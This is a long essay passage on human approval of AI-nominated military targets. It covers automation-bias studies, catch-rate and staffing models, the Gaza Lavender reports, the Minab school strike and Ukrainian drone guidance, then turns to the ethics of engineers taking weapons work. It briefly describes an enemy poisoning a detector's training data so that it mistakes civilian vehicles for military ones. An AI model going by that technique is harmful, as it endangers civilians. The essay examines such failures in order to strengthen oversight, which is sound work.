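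How often people switched after advice from the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

That pattern should concern armies that give officers a short course on a new tool before putting them to work. But switching was not always a mistake, because some of the AI's advice was right. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

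Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, respondents could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft. When that advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, and civilians 18.2%. These figures understate the mistakes because they leave out people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it.

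The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and trained, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose an army career.

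### Experiments with soldiers and trainee officers

A much larger experiment found soldiers wary of targeting software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on it, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

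This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will always defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. An officer who distrusts software may reject real launchers as well as misidentified farm lorries, and may trust a human colleague too much. Given the reports of very quick approvals in Gaza, a commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

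*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers watched video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person approaching their colleagues. The clips varied in the person's sex, clothes and carried object, such as a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' choices.

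Each trainee saw 12 clips, for 972 decisions in all, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) limits its conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. For example, a trainee who can see a phone in someone's hand does not need a label to identify it and is not fooled by a wrong one.

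These experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that how often an officer catches a machine's errors depends heavily on whether he can see the answer for himself. Holbrook's volunteers, who could not check the robot's claim, usually gave way. West Point cadets, who had a partial view of an aircraft and a guide to its features, seldom switched to a wrong answer. The Australian trainees had clear video and seem to have ignored the labels.

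Some parts of a strike decision, such as how to weigh soldiers' deaths against civilians', have no answer that a person can check by looking. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

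No group of cadets answered twice without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. But software may sway an officer more when it rates a strike as proportionate than when it identifies a lorry as a launcher, because he cannot check proportionality by looking harder. A human adviser may sway him just as much, so replacing the software with a staff officer might not solve the problem.

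### How far this applies to trained staff

Volunteers in an online experiment have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks like their real work. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI gave wrong labels, trained tutors got about 66% of those questions wrong, compared with 76% for online volunteers.

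Experts can still be misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
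|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Reading a mammogram is hard even for an expert, and in that respect is closer to interpreting a blurred drone image than to noticing a phone in someone's hand.

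Working conditions can also make trained staff less careful than they were in an experiment. Nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions and about half of those in the aircraft tests were wrong. An officer whose tool is right 95% of the time has much less reason to stay suspicious. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

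Fatigue may make officers more confident in their mistakes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

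Trained officers with clear video will probably do better than volunteers recruited online. But none of these experiments measured what share of a deployed system's errors officers catch during a war, after months of mostly good advice from it. An engineer who needs that figure has to measure it in the military unit that will use her tool.

### A simple model

Adding the detector's error rate to the earlier formula for wrongful strikes gives:

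Wrong strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the drone-video tool nominates 1,000 targets and 5% are wrong. If officers catch 90% of the 50 errors, the army makes 5 wrong strikes, compared with 40 if they catch 20%.

Officers also reject some real launchers. The number of good targets lost is:

Good targets lost = nominations × share that are right × share of those that officers reject

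*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how well people catch an AI's errors must also measure how often they leave its correct work alone. The table shows why, using invented rates for the same 1,000 nominations.

| Officers | Wrong nominations rejected | Good nominations rejected | Wrong strikes | Good targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with clear video | 90% | 2% | 5 | 19 |
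| Hurried | 20% | 2% | 40 | 19 |
| Distrustful of the software | 90% | 20% | 5 | 190 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 25 | 475 |

The distrustful officers protect farm workers as well as the careful officers do, but they let 190 launchers go. Some of those launchers will turn up again the next day, but others may fire on a town before then. How much that matters depends on the war, so nobody can choose the best reviewing standard from the table alone. Still, commanders who see only the last column will be tempted to push officers to approve more.

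Staffing limits how carefully officers can look:

Time per nomination = officers × working time each ÷ nominations

Five officers who each spend ten hours a day reviewing have 3,000 minutes between them, or three minutes for each of 1,000 nominations. The army would need 17 officers to give each nomination ten minutes. If it keeps five officers and the software produces 10,000 nominations, each nomination gets 18 seconds. These averages can also overstate the time available, because launchers tend to come out at the same time. If 300 of the nominations arrive in one hour, the five officers have one minute for each.

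Improving the detector may help less than an engineer expects. Suppose she cuts the share of wrong nominations from 5% to 1%. If officers still catch 80% of errors, wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations fall from 10 to 2, but if they trust the better detector so much that they catch only 20%, wrong strikes fall only to 8. These catch rates are invented, but Lyell and Coiera's finding is a reason to test the officers again whenever she improves the software.

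### Errors that the officer and the machine share

Even the most careful officer will miss some errors. If an army's database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers left years ago and a clinic moved in, the software will nominate the building. An officer who checks the nomination against the same database will find that it matches. The program that sent an American convoy down a dangerous road in Iraq made this kind of mistake, and an officer who read the same records would have made it too.

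These shared errors limit the catch rate. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong nominations look right in everything the officer can see. Even if he spots the other 30, his catch rate is only 60%, and the army makes 20 wrong strikes. More time, better training and a stronger sense of responsibility would not prevent those strikes.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If two officers each catch 80% of errors and make their mistakes independently, 2 of 50 wrong nominations get past both of them. If they look at the same blurred still and miss the same errors, 10 get past both, as many as would get past one officer alone.

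An enemy may deliberately fool both the detector and the officer with a good enough decoy launcher. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an enemy could also tamper with a detector's training data so that it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and that neither the operator nor the system could detect this in real time. That is true if the officer sees only a label and a score, but an officer who can watch clear original video has a good chance of noticing a farm lorry, because his eyesight does not depend on the detector's training.

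### What an engineer can build in

The easiest improvement is to show the officer the original images, with the date and time of each. The Israeli experiment supports giving approvers more detail, which removed their extra reluctance to act on the software's information. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the extra strikes they approve are right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The tool should therefore show evidence that the officer can judge for himself, such as the video, and not just a written explanation of why the software identified the vehicle as a launcher. None of these experiments tested the effect of showing dates, but an officer cannot notice that a picture is three years old if its date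 is not on the screen.

The engineer can also have the officer identify what he sees before the tool reveals its label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest something similar, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompts to think first reduced people's overreliance on AI. This is not enough, because the volunteers in Holbrook's study also answered first and then deferred to the robot. Asking the officer first probably works best when the video is good. If the tool shows him only vehicles it has flagged as launchers, he will guess the label before he sees it, so the tool should also show him some vehicles it has not flagged.

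The wording of a label may also affect how much people trust it. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people labeled targets with a software agent and showed the most distrust when it reported what it "thinks" a target is. The paper suggests that people may more readily accept a report at face value when the agent says it has "marked" a target. The experiment wasn't designed to test the wording, so this is only a guess, but writing "possible launcher" instead of "launcher" is an easy change.

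Of these measures, only independent data raises the maximum share of the machine's errors that reviewers can catch. For a vehicle, the data could be a second drone's view from another angle. For a building, it could be a recent photograph and a list of schools and clinics that does not come from the targeting database. Two feeds are not independent if both draw on the same old record, so the engineer has to trace where each one gets its information. The case for this measure rests more on logic than on experiments, and the second drone cannot watch anything else while it is checking a target.

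The army can measure its catch rate with planted test cases. The tool would occasionally show an officer a recorded farm lorry as if it were a live nomination, then show him whether he had judged it correctly. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag. Planted cases also give officers feedback they seldom get in war. Holbrook's volunteers never learned whether the robot had been right, and they went on trusting random advice. If Lyell and Coiera are right that people are more careful with automation whose accuracy varies, regular planted errors may also keep officers alert.

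The army needs many planted cases to get a reliable result. If officers catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Some of the planted cases should be real launchers, so that rejecting everything does not earn a perfect score. The software must also ensure that no approval of a planted case can reach a unit that can fire.

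Limits on how quickly people can approve strikes have some support, but there is little evidence for any particular number. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. One of the studies behind those figures tested how quickly people in a laboratory could understand traffic around an automated car. Noticing a car in the next lane is much easier than working out whether three men beside a lorry are soldiers. The group calls five seconds a minimum and does not claim it guarantees real oversight.

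A cap on the number of nominations per officer would help more than a five-second delay, because it stops the queue from growing when many targets appear at once. The tool could hold the extra nominations until another officer is free. Some launchers will get away as a result, and commanders will object, so the engineer and the customer should agree on the cap before the war starts.

Targeting software can also prompt the officer to record what he saw that justified the attack. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Typing a reason is a weaker form of accountability, and a tired officer may paste the same sentence every time. The software should ask for a reason only when he approves a strike, so that attacking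 never takes less effort than holding fire. A specific question, such as how many people are within fifty metres of the vehicle, is harder to answer without looking.

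## What approval has amounted to in recent wars

No army is known to have published how often its officers caught mistaken targets in a war. Public knowledge of approval in practice comes from journalists, investigators and some of the people who gave it. Israeli intelligence officers said they spent about twenty seconds approving each name chosen by software. American forces attacked an Iranian school that a military database listed as a naval site. Ukrainian drone operators pick targets on live video and let software steer the drone over the last stretch.

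### Gaza: a name and twenty seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told him about Lavender, a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for people with similar habits, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often.

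Clear video can show an officer whether a vehicle is a launcher or a farm lorry, but not whether a man belongs to Hamas. Being in suspicious-looking WhatsApp groups does not prove membership either, since a plumber with hundreds of customers may be in them too. To check a name properly, the officer would have to read the intelligence behind it.

The officers told Abraham that the army did not require this. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found roughly 90% of them correct. After that, officers could act on the list without examining the raw intelligence. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, though the number rose and fell with the threshold that commanders chose. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sources said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers,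 militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human". His main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in 26 days.

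Another system told the army when a marked man had entered his home. Hours could pass before the bomb fell, and sometimes the man had left by then while his family was still inside. In the first weeks, according to two of the sources, army commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders. An approver who checked every name carefully would still have been working within those limits.

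The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

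Later evidence favours the officers' account of what the software does. The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described a tool that takes known members of a group, calculates features of the people around them, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He also insisted that people make the decisions. The public has the officers' testimony about how closely analysts checked the names, and a statement of policy that differs from it. Both could be true, because a policy can require careful checks without giving analysts the time to make them.

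The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces followed the law. The report supports what Abraham's sources said about the limits on civilian deaths. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The comparison covers the whole war and leaves out fighters whom Israel could not name, so it can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate.

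Careful checking could still make a difference. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that an Israeli intelligence officer had found people wrongly flagged as possible militants because of a spreadsheet attached to their profiles. He caught the error by opening the file, which was titled "finals" in Arabic and listed students taking an exam.

An engineer who built Lavender's scoring model would have known about the 10% error rate, because the army had measured it. If she also knew that approval took 20 seconds, she could not reasonably rely on the approvers to find the mistakes.

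### Iran: the school in Minab

Strikes on the Minab area began at about 10:45 a.m. on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iranian working week, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. At least six hit an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Missiles also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school next to it, where between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. Counts of the dead range from the UN investigators' figure of at least 156 to the 182 reported by Iranian state media.

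The school's land had once been part of the base. Air Force Times reported that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating the two by 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media. None of this depends on secret sources, and anyone could have found much of it online before the war.

The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Within two weeks, officials had told The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data.

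In September, UN investigators went further and concluded that a Tomahawk missive had been aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). They also concluded that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

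Approval of a fixed target like this one normally takes far longer than twenty seconds and involves many people. Former officials described the procedure to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice anything odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Anyone who had recognised the school would have taken it off the list.

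### Why nobody caught the error

The explanations for what went wrong come mostly from unnamed officials. In September, Bloomberg published a detailed account based on people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to the summary of that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that the analyst's tool was not linked to the official target database. For almost seven years, the correction did not reach the people who chose the targets.

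Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before it was hit. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If a fresh check of a fixed target takes half an hour, ten people working ten-hour days could check 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would need fifty.

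Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives a more damaging explanation. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

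If that is right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it. An engineer can make a warning harder to bypass, for example by locking an old entry until someone attaches a recent image. A senior commander can still order the lock removed, but investigators can then trace that decision to him.

### Blaming people and blaming AI

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. They said analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, whose report Air Force Times carried, that the military had almost certainly struck coordinates it had been given,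 though he had no inside knowledge.

The September reporting focuses more on the software. According to Erfan's summary, staff used Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The error got into the database because people misclassified the building and didn't correct the entry. Maven's speed, and the belief that it would catch old data, help explain why the error remained until the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* similarly attributes the strike to outdated data combined with a fast, software-supported process and too little human review. Erfan's headline goes too far, since the failures he describes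 also include old intelligence and deep staff cuts.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a good point about the data, because the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the target database. Whether Palantir should have acted on deficiencies depends on what it knew, which the public record does not show. If its engineers had learned that officers relied on Maven to catch old entries, they should have told the officers plainly that it did not. If the officers had assumed this without the engineers knowing, the fault lies more with whoever trained the officers.

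Palantir later added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing exactly the gap that investigators had identified. The new functions show that such checks were possible to build, but not that Palantir was negligent for lacking them in February. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

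### What the unpublished inquiry could settle

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. An official told NPR that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Cohen, the investigating officer submitted the findings to Central Command in April. After a notable strike, analysts normally conduct a separate review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. That review had not begun by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

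When Fox News asked President Trump whether he would release the findings, he said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By late September, the Pentagon had still published nothing.

Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether the officers who gave the final approval saw the warnings about old data, or whether their superiors had already dismissed them. The answer matters for judging the approval step, because officers who saw the warnings had reason to stop and did not, while officers whose superiors had dismissed them approved a target whose file looked sound. It is also unclear whether any reviewer asked for a comparison of satellite images.

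Maven's role is also uncertain. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used it to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the result. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model then built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Air Force Times says the software generated hundreds of coordinates. Neither figure shows whether the school was among the targets.

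The inquiry also bears on the UN mission's finding of recklessness. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. A commander who dismissed a warning that his data was years old would come much closer to recklessness than an officer who never saw such a warning. International courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians.

### What changed after Minab

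Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, according to a later Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more public information to the process and strengthened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

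The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because a school's website could contradict an entry that every officer and program had been copying for years. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If an analyst finds another school, someone has to make sure the correction reaches the people who need it, and the process failed at that step in 2019.

Officers may also rely too much on the new checks, since some reportedly trusted Maven to catch stale intelligence even before it had the ability to. The Pentagon should therefore measure how many outdated entries Maven misses and give that figure to the people who approve strikes.

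### Ukraine: the operator picks and the software steers

The pilot of a small attack drone often loses the video link in the last seconds of flight, when the drone drops behind trees or comes close to an enemy jammer. Ukrainian companies therefore sell modules that take over the steering. The pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and the software keeps it in the centre of the picture until the drone hits it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

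These drones are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person has selected the target. The operator sees the actual vehicle moments before the attack, so his approval covers one engagement and rests on current information. After lock-on, he cannot call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle once the link has gone, and the software might drift from the target to a similar vehicle beside it. These risks last seconds, whereas the Minab database entry had been wrong for years.

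Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk, of Aero Center, gave two reasons. Automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets, because soldiers camouflage nearly everything near the front, and an operator can stop the drone from hitting civilians. A 2021 US Air Force experiment gives his caution some support. A targeting program whose output showed 90% confidence was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions. The general in charge blamed this on the wrong training data.

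Matviyuk does not object to autonomy on principle. He wants operators to do less and less of the work, and he thinks autonomous targeting is already effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His company's rule that a person makes the final decision may therefore change as the software improves. An engineer who joined the company because of that rule would need to ask how long it will last.

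Air Force Times notes that Iran's fixed military sites fit his description of uncamouflaged targets. But nobody had hidden the school in Minab either. A detector could have recognised the building correctly without detecting that its users had changed. Good image recognition helps more with finding a tank under a net than with determining what people do inside a building.

An operator with clear video can also use it to murder people. In May 2025, the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson for months, killing almost 150, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The operators could see whom they were attacking and had the time and power to hold fire, so no improvement to the approval step would have helped. The decision that would have mattered for an engineer in that case was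 whether to supply the Russian army at all.

### Where approval failed and where it had no chance

The table compares the three settings. The Gaza column follows Abraham's sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes, and the Minab column relies partly on unnamed American officials.

| | Gaza, Lavender | Minab | Ukrainian drones with last-stage guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved or chose | Intelligence officers, one name at a time | Reviewers, lawyers and commanders, working from a standing list | The operator flying the drone |
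| What they went on | A name on a list and a check that it was a man's | A database entry that was years out of date | Live video of the target |
| How long they had | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Years on the list, then reportedly rushed final checks | The flight, then moments before lock-on |
| What could have exposed an error | The intelligence file behind the name | A recent image, the school's website or the 2019 note | A closer look before lock-on |

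According to Abraham's sources, the army deliberately left out the conditions for real approval in Gaza. It had accepted an error rate of about 10% and did not ask its officers to find the errors. Calling this a failure of the approvers would make them a moral crumple zone, but an officer who kept approving names, knowing that one in ten was wrong, still bears some of the blame.

Minab is a harder case because the procedure had safeguards, including lawyers, a final review and alerts about old data. Somebody reportedly chose to go ahead without acting on the alerts, so a commander's decision may have defeated the approval process before the last officer saw the target. More time to review the same database entry would not have helped that officer.

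The Ukrainian arrangement comes closest to approval that works, but the operator's task is easier. He is usually looking at soldiers or vehicles near a front line, and each drone attacks one target. If commanders gave him a list of buildings in a distant city, he could not tell from live video alone what was inside them.

### Whether the strikes would have been worse without it

Removing the human approver from Lavender would apparently have changed little. The women whom officers screened out might have died, and perhaps some of the people on the exam list too, but most of the people wrongly identified would have been targeted either way. Operators of Ukrainian drones seem to prevent many more errors. If Matviyuk is right, software alone would miss more than half of the targets and endanger more civilians.

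Human approval did not save the school, and a machine that attacked everything in the database without approval would have attacked it too. But American reviewers may have removed other schools and clinics from the list over the years. Reporters seldom hear about attacks that an officer prevented, whereas 156 deaths bring UN investigators. The public record therefore understates how useful approval is, by an amount nobody can estimate. An army could correct this by publishing how many nominations its officers rejected and how many of those rejections later proved right.

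By Albergotti's argument, software that checked every listed building against current satellite images might well have spotted the school that people missed. That is a good reason to add such software as a check, but not to remove the approver, because the same program might miss a school with no playground or website that a local source could identify.

### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, two days after the UN mission released its report, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The commission cannot pass laws. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and the ethicist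 Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston.

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, and that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it. According to a Just Security article on what Congress should do about civilian protection, many AI systems are opaque, so operators may not be able to tell how the software reached a recommendation or when its output has become unreliable, especially at greater speed and scale.

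The warning about speed closely fits the officers' account of Gaza. Speed only partly explains Minab, because the military had years to correct the entry before the war began. A legal minimum time for each approval would have made the Israeli officer spend more than 20 seconds on a name, but he would also have needed the file. For the school, a more useful law would have barred any strike on a building until someone had examined a recent image of it and searched public sources for its current use.

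## Setting conditions, refusing the work, and being replaced

No such law exists, so an engineer who wants officers to examine each target properly has to press her employer or its customer for it. She can take the job as offered, take it only if a person must approve every engagement, join and argue for better safeguards, or refuse. Whichever she prefers, she will probably hear that someone else will build the software if she doesn't.

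### "If I don't, someone else will"

One argument against refusing is that the army will get its detector either way, so the engineer would lose her salary without saving anyone. A stronger version adds that her replacement may care less about sparing farm lorries, so a conscientious engineer ought to take the job. Jai Galliott's case for staying in weapons work and building in limits relies partly on this stronger version.

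Both versions of the argument are only about results. A hired killer is still a murderer even if his client had a second killer waiting and the victim would have died anyway. So the argument can't justify plainly wrongful work, such as tuning a detector for attacks on civilians. It has more force when the work may be permissible and the engineer wants to know whether she does any good by taking part.

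Every engineer qualified for the job can argue that someone else would take it if they refused. If a hundred engineers each say this, each of them may be right, even though the army could not have had the software if they had all refused.

### Williams's George

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in 1973. Venkatesh (2024) retells it in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*. George, a recently graduated chemist, is out of work, and his family is suffering as a result. A laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He opposes such weapons, but he learns that if he declines, the person hired instead will pursue the research in a way that leads to more dangerous weapons.

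A utilitarian, who holds that people should choose whatever produces the most well-being overall, would tell George to accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would be less dangerous. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to other people's. If George refuses and his rival develops a worse weapon, that weapon comes from the rival's aims. But by accepting, George would make developing chemical weapons an aim of his own and act against a conviction around which he has built his life. Williams said George would then lose his integrity, meaning the unity between a person, his convictions and his actions.

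Williams thought people should sometimes act against their convictions. In a companion case, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that he should. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, whose reply Venkatesh discusses, argues that under any plausible morality people should set their commitments aside in an emergency, and that extreme poverty makes emergencies common. An invasion is also an emergency, so a Ukrainian programmer who refused all weapons work in 2021 had a much harder choice in March 2022.

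Integrity explains why an engineer may refuse the work even if refusing saves nobody, but only if she has a conviction to protect. Someone who has no objection to weapons and merely dislikes the customer is not in George's position. The engineer's integrity also does nothing for the farm workers who die because her replacement skipped the tests. The replacement is to blame for their deaths, but the engineer could have prevented them.

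On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, an engineer who is easy to replace is less to blame for a wrongful strike because her contribution is less essential, but she still bears some blame. If she refuses the work, she contributes nothing to what her replacement does. If she joins to make the tool safer, she is complicit in the wrongful strikes that still happen, but like Oskar Schindler she may have acted rightly overall if she prevents enough others. To judge that, she has to estimate how much difference she would make.

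### Estimating the difference

Suppose the drone-video tool will nominate 1,000 targets in its first year, 50 of them wrongly. Hurried officers catch 20% of the errors, which leaves 40 wrong strikes. If someone on the team persuades the customer to give officers the source video and enough time to watch it, the officers catch 80% of the errors, which leaves 10 wrong strikes. If nobody fills that person's post, the tool is not ready that year, and the army makes 20 wrong strikes using older methods.

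The engineer has to estimate the chance that the post stays empty, her own chance of winning the better approval step, and her replacement's chance of winning it. The expected numbers of wrong strikes are then:

If she joins = 40 − (30 × her chance of winning the better step)

If she refuses = (chance the post stays empty × 20) + (chance someone fills it × (40 − 30 × the replacement's chance))

| | Post stays empty | She wins the better step | Replacement wins it | Wrong strikes if she joins | Wrong strikes if she refuses |
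|---|---|---|---|---|---|
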